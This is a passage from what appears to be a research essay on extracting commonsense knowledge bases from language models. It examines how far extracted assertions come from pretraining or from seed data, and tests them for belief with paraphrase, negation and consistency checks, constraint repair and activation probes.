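3. Count how many words one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the new object into the nearest seed object.
4. Divide by the number of words in the longer of the two.

The distance ranges from 0 for identical phrases to 1 for phrases with no words in common. Adding one word turns "save life" into "save person life", and the longer phrase has three words, so the distance is 0.33. More than 75 percent of the new assertions scored at least 0.5, and Bosselut and colleagues conclude that most of them differ significantly from the seeds.

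I don't think the test can support that. The subjects and objects in this version of ConceptNet average only 1.72 words, and if neither phrase has more than two words, any difference scores at least 0.5. For example, "food" and "type of food" are exactly 0.5 apart once "of" is removed. The test also covers only seeds about the same subject, so it can't detect a stock answer that the model learned from seeds about other things. Only the cases with no related seed at all, such as (driftwood, AtLocation, beach), look new, and even those should be tested on the from-scratch network first.

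### Changing the seeds

If an answer comes from the pretrained model, it should still appear when the seeds change. Nguyen and Razniewski built two GPT2-XL knowledge bases that differ only in their seeds, which allows a rough test. The version trained on ConceptNet scored 27 points higher on saliency and nine points higher on typicality than the one trained on Ascent++.

The seeds must account for these gaps. The output also resembled the seeds, since raters had found ConceptNet itself more salient than Ascent++ by 17 points. Anyone who saw only the Ascent++ version would have concluded that GPT2-XL captures little of what people find relevant, but the ConceptNet version contradicts this. The comparison doesn't show which feature of the seeds caused the gaps, because Ascent++ is both ten times larger than ConceptNet and stranger in content.

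Nguyen and Razniewski compare the totals but not the assertions. A natural next step would be to keep only the assertions that appear in both versions, then delete any found in either seed set. Those left would be much more likely to reflect GPT2-XL's own knowledge. The same comparison would help explain why the sock drawer is far more common in the ConceptNet version's answers than in its seeds. If the Ascent++ version also puts a sixth of all things there, the tendency probably comes from pretraining.

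Wang, Ilievski and colleagues (2021), in *Do Language Models Perform Generalizable Commonsense Inference?*, varied the seeds in a more controlled way. They fine-tuned GPT2-XL on ConceptNet, ATOMIC and a collection of science facts, with no test subject appearing in training. They then removed some or all of the seeds whose objects also occurred in the test set. The model did much better on test questions whose answers it had seen as objects of other seeds, and this advantage shrank as they removed those seeds. Removing the seeds made almost no difference on questions whose answers the model had never seen. Much of what fine-tuning adds, then, is a set of likely answers to match with new subjects. The scoring exaggerates this somewhat, because it measures word overlap with reference answers, so a model scores higher if it picks up the collection's phrasing.

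### Cutting the seeds to a handful

The fewer the seeds, the more of a model's output must come from pretraining. Bosselut and colleagues had no people rate COMET's runs on parts of ATOMIC, but perplexity allows a comparison with the from-scratch network:

| Training | Perplexity (lower is better) |
| --- | --- |
| Pretrained, 1% of the seeds | 23.8 |
| Pretrained, 10% | 13.7 |
| Pretrained, 50% | 11.8 |
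| Pretrained, all | 11.1 |
| From scratch, all | 15.2 |

The pretrained model with a tenth of the seeds did about as well as the network trained from scratch on all of them. For this model and this collection, pretraining replaced roughly 640,000 human-written assertions. That is a lot of crowd work, but enough seeds can also make up for a lack of pretraining.

The interface view is that fine-tuning mainly teaches a model to express knowledge it already contains. The main evidence for this comes from a T5 model that Da and colleagues trained on 69 assertions, three per relation. Two of their other experiments also support it.

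One experiment used 30 examples per relation and shuffled the sentence patterns, so that questions about where something is might carry the wording for what it wants. T5's score for word overlap with human answers fell from 18.7 to 11.3, below the 13.5 it reached with meaningless new symbols for the relations. If T5 had learned everything from the seeds, the shuffling shouldn't have mattered, because each relation still had its own consistent pattern. It was evidently relying on what the words had meant in pretraining.

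In the other, they measured how much each part of a smaller T5 changed during fine-tuning. The attention layers, which control how the model combines information from different words, changed more than the feed-forward layers, where earlier research had located much of a model's stored knowledge. This fits the interface view, but it is weaker evidence, since a small change in the right place can have a large effect.

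A network trained from scratch scored 83.5 percent on ConceptNet, although it had no pretrained knowledge to draw on. This is compatible with the finding that fine-tuning teaches only an interface, because the two results concern very different amounts of training. With 69 assertions, a from-scratch network would hardly produce English, so T5's answers must draw on pretraining. With 100,000 or 710,000, the seeds contain enough content to answer many of the questions without it. Da and colleagues' figures support this explanation. With three examples per relation, the smallest T5 scored 8.8 for word overlap and the largest 14.4. With 300, they scored 23.5 and 26.7, so the size of the pretrained model mattered much less.

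The interface view also fits some models better than others. When GPT2-XL was trained on the same few examples, raters accepted only 40.1 percent of its answers, compared with 36.6 percent without fine-tuning and 72.5 percent with the full set. GPT2-XL may have had the knowledge but been slow to learn the format, or it may have learned a good deal of common sense from the million seeds. These results don't show which, and that is a problem because several of the best-known extracted knowledge bases were built with GPT2-XL.

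In their 2021 study, Wang and colleagues also trained GPT2-XL on two of their three collections before moving to the third. The model still needed just as many examples from the third collection. A simple version of the interface view does not predict this, because a model that had learned a general way of stating common sense in the first round should have needed fewer. What the model learns seems to be tied to the relations and phrasing of one collection.

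### Facts from a network that has none

Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, showed that training only the prompt and leaving the model's weights unchanged doesn't avoid this problem either. They tested BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills in blanks, mostly on facts about named entities, such as where someone was born.

They replaced the words of the prompt with a few adjustable vectors, in effect invented words, between the subject and the blank. They tuned these vectors on up to 1,000 example facts per relation, none of which appeared in the test, and kept BERT's weights fixed. Accuracy rose from 31.1 percent with hand-written prompts to 48.6 percent with the tuned vectors. This gain could mean that BERT held many more facts than people had thought.

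The same training on a BERT with random weights produced prompts that got 19.9 percent right on a slightly different version of the test, compared with 50.8 percent for the real BERT. The random network held no facts, so its correct answers must have come from what the prompts had learned. Nearly all of them were simply the most common answer for the relation. Because 72 percent of the places in the "continent" relation are in Antarctica and 60 percent of the people in the "native language" relation speak French, a prompt that always produces "Antarctica" or "French" does well. A simple word-counting program fitted to the examples scored higher, at 24.6 percent. It had learned, for instance, that anything with "football" in its name is probably a member of FIFA.

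Zhong and colleagues then split the test into easy facts, which the word-counting program or a BERT retrained from random weights could predict from the examples, and hard facts, which neither could. Trained prompts beat hand-written ones by 34 points on the easy facts and by 9 points on the hard ones. So the trained prompts did bring out more of BERT's knowledge, but much less than the overall score suggests. They also introduced errors, such as placing Snowdon, a mountain in Wales, in Antarctica.

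The same split would work well for commonsense knowledge bases, though the field has rarely used it. One would fit a simple program to the seeds, have it guess the most common objects for each relation and for each word in the subject, and set aside every assertion it gets right, such as "PersonX doesn't have time".

### A student that outscored its teacher

A similar problem arises with GPT2-XL, the small model that West and colleagues trained on ATOMIC-10x. GPT-3 wrote all the assertions in the training data. Yet on 1,000 questions about new events, raters accepted 78.4 percent of the trained model's answers and 73.3 percent of GPT-3's, even though no critic had filtered that data. Without this training, GPT2-XL scored 45.1 percent.

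West and colleagues tentatively suggest that training removes some of GPT-3's mistakes and that the student benefits from having only one task. The first explanation seems plausible to me. GPT-3's answers are random samples, and its mistakes vary from sample to sample while its good answers recur. A student trained on millions of these samples will therefore tend to reproduce the good answers.

The result is useful to anyone who wants a cheap generator, but the student's answers don't show what either GPT2-XL or GPT-3 knows. A 33-point gain came from another model's text, so the answers can't be attributed to what GPT2-XL already knew. The student has also smoothed out some of GPT-3's errors, which someone studying GPT-3 would want to see.

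### How far prompting with a few examples helps

Prompting a model with three or ten examples avoids most of this problem, because a few assertions about nails and haircuts can't teach it where wombats are found. When Da and colleagues put three examples per relation in GPT-3's prompt, its acceptance rate rose from 39.9 to 71.7 percent, and the model must already have had almost all of the knowledge behind that gain. GPT2-XL gained less than a percentage point from the same prompts.

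The examples still influence the length and style of the answers, and they can suggest stock answers. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) found that the choice of examples affects which facts a model recalls, and that models hold more facts than even the best single prompt brings out. Da and colleagues averaged their results over five sets of examples, which is a sensible minimum.

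The larger risk is in how people choose the prompt. In one case from Zhong and colleagues, an automatic search for better wordings changed "has the position of" to "has the position of a". The change raised the share of cases in which BERT answered "bishop", the most common answer in the training examples, from 10 percent to 51 percent. A researcher who tries twenty wordings and keeps the one that best matches an existing knowledge base may be doing the same thing by hand. It is safer to choose the wording before looking at any reference answers, or to report the results for all twenty.

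### Newer controls

Recent work has mostly confirmed that a model can hold a fact without being able to state it, as the interface view requires. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) describes models that had learned facts as plain statements and could complete those statements almost perfectly, but got none right when the request came as a list. Copying one internal state from a statement-completion request into a list request raised accuracy from 0 to 96 percent. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that letting reasoning models think before answering recovers 40 to 65 percent of the facts they have encoded but can't state directly, compared with less than 20 percent of facts they haven't encoded. Both papers test factual knowledge rather than commonsense assertions.

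For fine-tuning itself, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a measure of how much a model has absorbed from its training examples:

EDL = Σ (loss on example i just before training on it − average loss of the finished model on new examples)

The sum runs over all the training examples, and the result is a number of bits. Suppose two models both start with a loss of 9 bits per assertion and finish at 2. One drops to 3 after a single example and to 2 after the second, so its total is 7 + 1 = 8 bits. The other improves steadily over 1,400 examples, for a total of about 4,900. Scores taken before and after training would be identical, but the first model needed only a hint and the second had to learn the material. (The numbers are invented.)

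This closely fits the question about COMET. Donoway and colleagues show that learning a format produces a brief early effect, separate from learning new abilities, and that memorizing random answers adds almost nothing to the total because it doesn't help with new examples. Their evidence comes from proofs and toy models, so it would still need to be tried on commonsense seeds. The test assertions would also need to be truly new, because in a test set full of rewordings, like ConceptNet's, memorized seeds would count as general knowledge.

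EDL gives one figure for a whole training run, but *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) suggests a way to sort individual assertions. It found that models learned the identification code of a medical term faster if the pretrained model already had a weak association between the two. An inspector could likewise record how many training passes a model needs before it reproduces each seed, and treat the seeds it learns quickly as probably partly known before training.

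The cleanest control is to decide in advance what the model will learn in pretraining. *LECAT* (2026) trained a small GPT-2 from scratch on 2.1 million short texts, mostly simple stories, and planted statements about two invented categories, valins (who are poor) and pezzdens (which are fast). The paper studied how models learn about categories, but the design would also work for extraction. One could fine-tune such a model on ordinary seeds that never mention valins, then ask what valins are like. If the model answered "poor" for valins but not for everyone else, the answer could only have come from pretraining. The planted material appeared once in every hundred texts, far more often than most everyday facts do. Planting it less often would show how much pretraining text is needed before extraction can recover a belief.

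## Comparing extracted assertions with the model's other answers

Even an assertion that clearly comes from pretraining is only one answer to one prompt. A model that completes "umbrella, UsedFor" with "keep off rain" may answer a reworded question differently. The simplest check is to ask the question in several forms and compare the answers.

Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021), in *BeliefBank*, build a working definition of belief on this idea. A system appears to believe that eagles are birds if it gives the same answer to different wordings of the question and correct answers about what follows, such as whether eagles lay eggs. Applied to the umbrella assertion, with a negated version added, this gives four tests:

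| Test | Question | Expected answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verdict | Do umbrellas keep off rain? | yes |
| Paraphrase | Does an umbrella protect people from rain? | yes |
| Negation | Is it true that umbrellas don't keep off rain? | no |
| Consequence | In a shower, does a person with an open umbrella stay drier than one without? | yes |

A model can pass all four tests on a false assertion, which suggests that the error is settled and not a guess.

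### Negative commonsense knowledge

Models have had particular trouble with facts about what is not true. In *Say What You Mean!*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2023) collected 4,000 assertions from ConceptNet, half true and half false, under six relations such as IsA and CapableOf. They gave each assertion to a model in two tasks. In the first, the model answered a yes-or-no question, such as whether lions live in the ocean. In the second, it was told to write a short factual sentence using keywords such as "lion, located at, ocean". With these keywords, the sentence is correct only if it contains a negation, as in "lions don't live in the ocean".

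Each prompt included two or ten worked examples, half of them negative, showing that a negated sentence was allowed. Software then checked the models' sentences for negation by searching for words such as "not" and "unable". Its classifications matched a human's in 95 of 100 cases.

The table shows the results for the false assertions, with ten examples in the prompt. All of the models are from OpenAI except Flan-T5, which is from Google.

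| Model | Correctly answered no (%) | Correctly wrote a negated sentence (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flan-T5, 11 billion parameters | 80.8 | 28.2 |
| text-davinci-001 | 81.6 | 55.4 |
| text-davinci-002 | 84.7 | 61.4 |
| code-davinci-002 | 81.8 | 68.8 |
| text-davinci-003 | 79.5 | 73.6 |
| ChatGPT | 85.7 | 78.4 |

Every model in the table did worse at writing than at answering, and the gaps were wider with only two examples. In that setting, text-davinci-002 scored 86.1 percent at answering and 48.7 percent at writing. With ten examples, the original GPT-3 negated 79.8 percent of the false assertions, but it also negated most of the true ones.

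Chen and colleagues call this a belief conflict and propose two causes. One is that models are more likely to write a positive sentence about words that often occur together. Worms and birds appear together in many texts, and models tended to write that worms can eat birds. When they sorted the assertions by how often their words occur together, three of the best models did worst on false assertions with the most frequent pairs and best on true assertions with the most frequent pairs.

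The other proposed cause is reporting bias. People seldom write down that lions don't live in the ocean, so a model has few such sentences to learn from, whereas questions answered with "no" are common. In support of this, raising the share of negative examples in the prompt made text-davinci-002 write more correct negations. Asking it to reason first, using prompt examples that stated a related fact such as where lions do live, raised its score on false assertions from 61.4 to 69.2 percent but lowered its score on true ones from 88.9 to 85.5 percent.

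Even if keywords are harder to understand than questions, that can't explain a gap of 23 points. When Chen and colleagues gave text-davinci-002 the keywords and asked for a yes or no, its accuracy fell by only four points.

The experiment by Chen and colleagues shows only that the model's yes-or-no answer and its sentence disagree. They treat the answer as the model's belief and the sentence as a failure to express it, but someone who cares about what a model writes in a story or a plan could just as reasonably give more weight to the sentence.

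This conflict is hard to see in a base of positive assertions, for two reasons. First, the base may contain (lion, AtLocation, savanna) and nothing about the ocean, which could be because the model rejects the ocean as a location, because its list was full, or because it happened to generate other places. Second, the format resembles the keyword task, since the model gets a subject and a relation and has to produce something that fits. When a COMET model generated (supermarket, CapableOf, buy milk), it had no way to express that a supermarket can't do this. The same model would therefore probably reject some of the false assertions in an extracted base if asked about them directly.

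### A model's verdicts on its own answers

In September 2023, ChatGPT answered "15" when asked for 7 + 8, but "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) measured how often language models contradict themselves in this way.

The researchers couldn't just ask a model whether its answer was right, because a model that always agrees would get a perfect score. For trivia questions, they had the model write one correct and one misleading answer, then showed it both in random order as options A and B and asked which was correct. The model is consistent if it picks the answer it had offered as correct, and guessing gives 50 percent. For arithmetic, they showed the model either its correct or its incorrect answer and asked whether it was true or false.

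GPT-4 was consistent 75.8 percent of the time on average, but its scores varied widely by task. It scored 95.3 percent on trivia, the task closest to extraction, and about 50 percent on recognizing which of two personas it had written a text for. Alpaca-30B, a much weaker open model, scored 79.9 percent on trivia.

Li and colleagues then fine-tuned Alpaca-30B on the answers it had generated and confirmed. After three rounds, its consistency on trivia reached 96.4 percent, while its accuracy rose only from 66.3 to 67.5 percent. Fine-tuning can therefore make a model's answers more consistent without making them much more accurate, so high consistency in a model trained this way is weaker evidence of what it learned in pretraining.

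A knowledge base often has several objects for one subject and relation, so checking only the top one leaves the others untested. *RankAlign* (2025) measures how likely a model is to generate each candidate as an answer and how likely it is to say "yes" when asked whether that candidate is correct, then correlates the two across the whole range of candidates. For questions about categories, such as what kind of thing a poodle is, the correlation was 0.76 for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. For an extracted knowledge base, a low correlation would show that the model's ranking of, for example, an elephant's abilities depends heavily on how the question is asked.

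### Whether the gaps have narrowed

No one seems to have published a rerun of the lion experiment on models from 2025 or 2026. In the original study, the gap narrowed from 26 points for text-davinci-001 to seven for ChatGPT, and Chen and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback helped. Later studies of other kinds of question have had mixed results.

Rewording a question now seems to do little harm to accuracy on average. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) compared twelve models' accuracy on the original wording with the accuracy of their majority answer across paraphrases, and no model's accuracy changed by more than three points. GPT-4.1's fell from 76.3 to 73.7 percent. But a majority answer leaves out the paraphrases that were outvoted, and a model can make different mistakes on two wordings and still have the same average accuracy. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM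 Moral Judgments?* (2026) found that five recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave the same verdict on both wordings of at least nine of ten moral dilemmas, though ten pairs are too few to distinguish 80 percent consistency from 100 percent.

The gap between the facts a model can state and those it can recognize as true depends on how much has been written about the subject. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, tested GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 models on stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could neither state nor recognize the most obscure facts. They could recognize facts with more coverage but often not state them, and they could do both for the best-covered facts. GPT-5.4 was right half the time when asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013. When asked to judge scores it was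 given, it accepted 80 percent of the correct ones and rejected 88 percent of the wrong ones.

Davidson and colleagues found the same order when they taught smaller open models invented facts. The models learned to recognize each fact before they could state it. The researchers then changed the answers and trained the models again. The models now stated only the new answer, but when asked, they confirmed both the new and the old.

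Accepting an assertion is therefore a lower bar than stating it. A "yes" can show that the model doesn't reject the assertion, but the model may also accept a rival one. More reasoning didn't close the gap between stating and recognizing either, and it made OpenAI's models more likely to accept both correct and incorrect statements. Stating and recognizing agree for the best-covered facts, which presumably include everyday ones such as what umbrellas are for but may not include common sense that people rarely write down.

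Models still handle negation poorly. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) inserted a negation into questions that models had answered correctly, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?". GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its original answer ("Madrid" in this example) 52 percent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 40 percent of the time. The rate ranged from 37 to 71 percent across all eight models.

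These are odd questions, and a model may treat the "not" as a mistake. The result also needs care as a test of belief. Models repeated their original answer more often when they were more confident of it, so answering "Madrid" again suggests that the model does hold that Madrid is the capital. A yes-or-no question about a negated statement avoids part of this problem because the model doesn't have to find a substitute answer.

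Models can also answer yes-or-no questions inconsistently. In simulations where models give opinions on statements, *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) compared their answers about whether a statement was true with their answers about whether it was false. When the models could see evidence, the two answers matched exactly in 215 of 288 pairs for a Qwen model and 210 of 288 for a Llama model. For every model tested, the mismatch between the true and false answers was larger than the effect of rewording the statement, so checking only paraphrases would miss the larger inconsistency.

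### Neighbouring questions

Asking the same question many times can also give false reassurance. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took 995 factual questions that a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had answered correctly in all 30 attempts. One question was which Brazilian was vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012. When they added misleading context, such as other agents agreeing on a different mathematician, accuracy fell from 100 to 33.8 percent.

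Xu and colleagues propose that a firmly held fact should come with knowledge of the facts around it. For each of 2,000 facts, they collected about eight neighbours, such as other events in the same person's career, and calculated a score:

score = p × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

*p* is the share of attempts in which the model gets the main question right, and p₁ to pₘ are the shares for the question's *m* neighbours. If a model always answers the main question correctly but gets the question's two neighbours right in 90 and 40 percent of attempts (invented figures), the score is the square root of 0.9 × 0.4, or 0.6.

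The score predicted which answers would stay correct under social pressure. Among facts that Qwen3 had always answered correctly, milder pressure cut accuracy by 17.6 percent for the highest-scoring third and by 28.8 percent for the lowest-scoring third. Three other models showed the same pattern. In the Qwen2.5 family, the difference between high-scoring and low-scoring facts showed no clear trend from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, so increasing model size doesn't seem to remove it.

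These facts all concern science, culture, society and sport. Nobody appears to have built such neighbourhoods for commonsense assertions, though it should be possible. For example, the assertion that an elephant can climb a tree has neighbours about how much elephants weigh, how much weight branches can bear and which animals climb. If a model gets these right but still affirms the assertion, it has probably learned the assertion as a phrase, with little connection to the related facts.

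Questions about consequences need more caution, because answering them takes reasoning as well as knowledge. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation*, gave models correct facts they had lacked, then set problems that depended on those facts. The facts helped surprisingly little, and some models did worse with them than without. Models sometimes ignored the new facts and sometimes used them but reasoned badly. A model that fails a consequence test may therefore hold the belief but reason badly from it. Limiting each test to a single reasoning step reduces the risk of mistaking bad reasoning for a missing belief.

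### BeliefBank and its successor

When a model's answers conflict, researchers can record the conflict or try to resolve it. BeliefBank resolves it with a separate program. The program stores each yes-or-no answer as a belief, weighted by the model's confidence. It also stores weighted constraints, such as "every dog has a tail" and "nothing is both a bird and a fish". Each answer the program changes and each constraint it leaves broken adds a penalty equal to its weight. The program finds the combination with the lowest total penalty, a type of problem known as weighted MaxSAT.

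Suppose a model gives these answers, with invented weights:

- "A wooden spoon is made of wood": yes, 0.9
- "Wood floats": yes, 0.7
- "A wooden spoon floats": no, 0.4

The rule is that if a wooden spoon is made of wood and wood floats, then a wooden spoon floats. The model's three answers violate this rule, which has an invented weight of 0.8.

| Possible repair | Cost of changed answers | Cost of the broken rule | Total |
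| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change nothing | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Deny that the spoon is made of wood | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Deny that wood floats | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Accept that the spoon floats | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |

The penalty for changing two or more answers is at least 1.1, so the program marks "the spoon floats" as true. But if the model's wrong answer had a higher confidence weight, 0.75, the smallest penalty would have come from marking "wood floats" as false. Because the method weights answers by confidence, a confident error can overturn a correct answer.

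Kassner and colleagues tested BeliefBank on 12,525 simple statements about 85 animals and plants, with 2,612 constraints drawn from ConceptNet and checked by hand. The model was Macaw, a question-answering version of T5. On its own, Macaw accepted about 98 percent of the true statements, but only 54 percent of everything it accepted was true. It accepted that a poodle is a bathroom. A "yes" from a model like this is weak evidence that a statement is true, and a test with only true statements would have made Macaw look nearly perfect.

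They measured accuracy with F1, which combines those two percentages, and consistency as the share of applicable constraints that the answers satisfied. The constraint program raised F1 from 69.3 to 85.8 and consistency from 72.5 to 96.0 percent. The gain in consistency is partly built in, because the program's task is to satisfy the constraints. That task doesn't guarantee a gain in accuracy, which came partly from people selecting correct rules.

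BeliefBank can also include related answers in a new prompt. Macaw at first answered that a swallow has gills, but answered correctly when the prompt included its own earlier answer that a swallow is not a fish. Adding such reminders to the constraints brought F1 to 86.6.

Some repairs introduced errors. Macaw correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but the program changed this answer because several weak hints together outweighed one strong constraint. For example, rats, like cats, have tails and, according to the model, catch mice.

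*Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) removed the need for handwritten rules. Its system, REFLEX, prompts a model to explain why each possible answer to a question might be true. It then queries the model on whether each statement in the explanation is true and whether the statements support the answer, and repeats the process for those statements. It also adds the negation of every statement and a rule that exactly one of the two should be true. This produces a network of more than 350 statements and rules per question, which a MaxSAT program then repairs.

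On three sets of science questions, adding this layer to a version of T5 with 11 billion parameters gave these results:

| Question set | Consistency before (%) | Consistency after (%) | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EntailmentBank | 87.0 | 96.1 | 79.4 | 79.9 |
| OBQA | 88.2 | 95.9 | 74.0 | 75.0 |
| QuaRTz | 85.7 | 96.6 | 80.2 | 80.0 |

REFLEX raised consistency by 8 to 11 points but hardly changed accuracy. The most likely reason for the difference from BeliefBank is that the rules now come from the model too, so they add no outside knowledge. Of 50 questions that REFLEX got wrong, about 30 percent involved a missing rule. In one case, it concluded that a person can't survive losing a lung, because no rule mentioned the other lung. A similar share involved false beliefs that REFLEX failed to correct.

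### Whose beliefs the repaired ones are

One objection to treating a repaired belief as the model's own is that the repair doesn't change the model's weights. If the program changes "a wooden spoon doesn't float" to its opposite, the model will presumably still give the old answer next time.

Kassner and colleagues largely accept this. In both papers, they attribute the repaired beliefs to the whole system, which includes the model, the memory and the constraint program. In the 2023 paper, they add that the model stays frozen and that they make no claim about how it reasons internally. When they call a REFLEX explanation faithful, they mean that it shows how the whole system reached its answer.

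That is a good reply for someone building a question-answering system, since users deal with the whole system. For inspecting the model, the network before repair is more informative because it still contains the contradictions that repair removes. In one example, the model accepted that heating ice melts it, that melting ice results in a puddle, and that these two facts together imply that heating ice leaves a puddle, but it rejected the conclusion that heating ice leaves a puddle.

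An inspector can still run the constraint program, as long as the original answers stay in the database. Each change the program proposes marks a conflict between the model's answers, and the proposed changes are easier to search than thousands of raw answers.

### Testing a sample from an extracted base

The following procedure needs only the model and a few days of one person's time.

1. Draw 200 assertions at random from the output before any critic has filtered it, and turn each into a plain sentence.
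2. Make a false control for each one by swapping in an object from another assertion with the same relation, such as "umbrellas are used for cutting bread". Discard any swap that happens to be true.
3. In separate conversations, ask whether each sentence is true, in three wordings fixed in advance. Ask each several times, because answers vary between runs, and use the same model settings as in the extraction.
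4. Ask whether the negated sentence is true. Avoid open questions such as what an umbrella is not used for.
5. Write one single-step consequence for each assertion, and also ask about the rule that connects the two. If the model rejects the rule, a wrong answer about the consequence doesn't count against the assertion.
6. For the controls, also give the model only the keywords and ask for a true sentence, as Chen and colleagues did. Count how often it writes a false one after answering "no" in step 3.
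7. Report the share of "yes" answers for assertions and controls side by side. In an invented example, 92 percent for assertions and 8 percent for controls would mean that the model separates them well. With 92 and 60 percent, its agreement would mean very little.
8. Sort the assertions that fail by relation and by test, and read them. An assertion that the model states but then rejects in every wording was probably filler. One that fails only under negation may be firmly held.

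## Comparing extracted assertions with the model's internal state

The tests so far compare a model's answers with its other answers. Researchers who have the model's weights can also examine the calculations behind those answers. If the calculations differ between true and false statements, researchers could check whether those for "umbrellas keep off rain" resemble the true group or the false group, whatever the model writes about umbrellas. Elicitation assumes that the model answers candidly, but this check might work even when it doesn't.

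### Training a probe

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer turns every token into a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, and those at the last token of a statement can draw on the whole statement. A probe is a small classifier that takes the activations and estimates a property of the statement, such as whether it is true. The usual kind multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

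P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

The *h* values are the activations. Training sets the *w* values and *b* but doesn't change the language model. A large positive *s* gives a probability near 1, and a large negative *s* gives a probability near 0. The probe gets only the activations, not the text. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) compares this to judging from a brain scan whether someone believes a claim.

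To test an extracted base, one would:

1. Write several hundred everyday statements that nearly everyone accepts or rejects, such as "shoes protect feet" and "shoes cut bread". Include negated ones, and cover all the relations in the base.
2. Run each statement through the model that produced the base, without the extraction prompt, and save the activations.
3. Train a probe for each layer and keep the one that does best on statements set aside for the purpose.
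4. Test this probe on relations that were absent from its training.
5. Turn the assertions in the base into sentences, run them through the model and apply the probe.
6. Repeat the procedure with controls.

Comparing extracted assertions with a model's internal state requires the model's weights. Outsiders have these for open models such as Llama and Gemma, but not for the OpenAI models behind the GPTKB knowledge bases.

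A probe can score well without detecting truth, so controls are needed. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Ruscio and Thompson, 2026) trains the same kind of probe on random labels. If this control probe scores as well as the real one, the real probe's success doesn't come from anything the model encodes about truth.

Another control uses a different model. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) tested whether a model's own activations predict the correctness of its answers better than another model's activations do. On factual questions, the model's own activations had an advantage of about 5 percent, and only where the models disagreed. A probe may therefore mostly detect which answers any model would get right. This is especially a problem for common sense, since nearly every model will classify "umbrellas keep off rain" as true. Assertions on which models differ reveal more about any one model.

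Negated sentences can also reveal that a probe does not track truth. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier re-examined a probe that was over 80 percent accurate on common facts. When they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", its accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 percent. The original statements contained no negations, so the probe had learned something that coincided with truth only in those statements.

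*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) raises a more basic objection. It found that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling stored knowledge, not whether its output is true. When a strong association leads a model to make an error, its internal processing can be nearly identical to when it answers correctly. Many errors in commonsense knowledge bases seem to be of this kind. For example, supermarkets are strongly associated with buying milk, so a probe might well classify "a supermarket can buy milk" as true.

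### Answers that a model encodes but doesn't state

Probes can also help to find out how much an extracted base leaves out. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tested whether models encode more facts than they state. They define knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones:

K = (pairs of a right and a wrong answer in which the right one scores higher) / (all such pairs)

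The score can come from the model's output or from a probe. If the probe gives a clearly higher K than any score based on the output, the model has what is called hidden knowledge.

One of their questions was which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. These are the scores for six answers from Gemma 2 9B:

| Answer | Correct | Probability of generating it | Probability of "True" when asked about it | Probe |
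| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Two right and four wrong answers make eight right-wrong pairs. The model would answer "BMW" about three times in four, but the probe ranks both right answers above all the wrong ones. The probe's scores are low, but K depends only on their order.

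The full study covered about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Three open models, Gemma, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, each answered every question 1,000 times with random sampling. A language model then graded the answers, and Gekhman and colleagues added the right answer if it was missing. They trained the probes on separate questions, mostly ones the probed model could answer.

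On average, K was 40 percent higher with the probe than with the best score based on the output. The gap was 57 percent for Gemma and 14 percent for Llama. For 56 percent of the questions, all 1,000 of the model's answers were wrong. In 9 percent of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer first even though the model had never generated it. Under stricter conditions, which also required the model to give the right answer a probability below 1 percent, the share was 7.2 percent.

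The probe must have learned more than which answers the model tends to give. Its positive training examples were the model's own top answers, so if it had learned only that tendency, an answer that never came up in 1,000 attempts would have ranked near the bottom.

A base that records what a model outputs will therefore miss some of what the model encodes, however often one repeats the questions. The number of assertions isn't a lower bound on what the model encodes, though, because a base of 100 million also contains guesses that the model may not encode. A probe can't fill in the missing entries by itself, because it scores answers but can't write them. In this study the missing answers came from Wikidata. For common sense, an inspector could take candidates from ConceptNet or from another model's base.

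Gekhman and colleagues tested facts about named entities, not common sense. Their definition would need adjusting for everyday knowledge, where answers don't divide neatly into right and wrong. An umbrella, for example, has several uses, some more typical than others. The gap could also be much larger or smaller. Models should state what umbrellas are for more easily than who released an obscure singer's records. But when people rarely write something down, models may encode it and still not readily state it.

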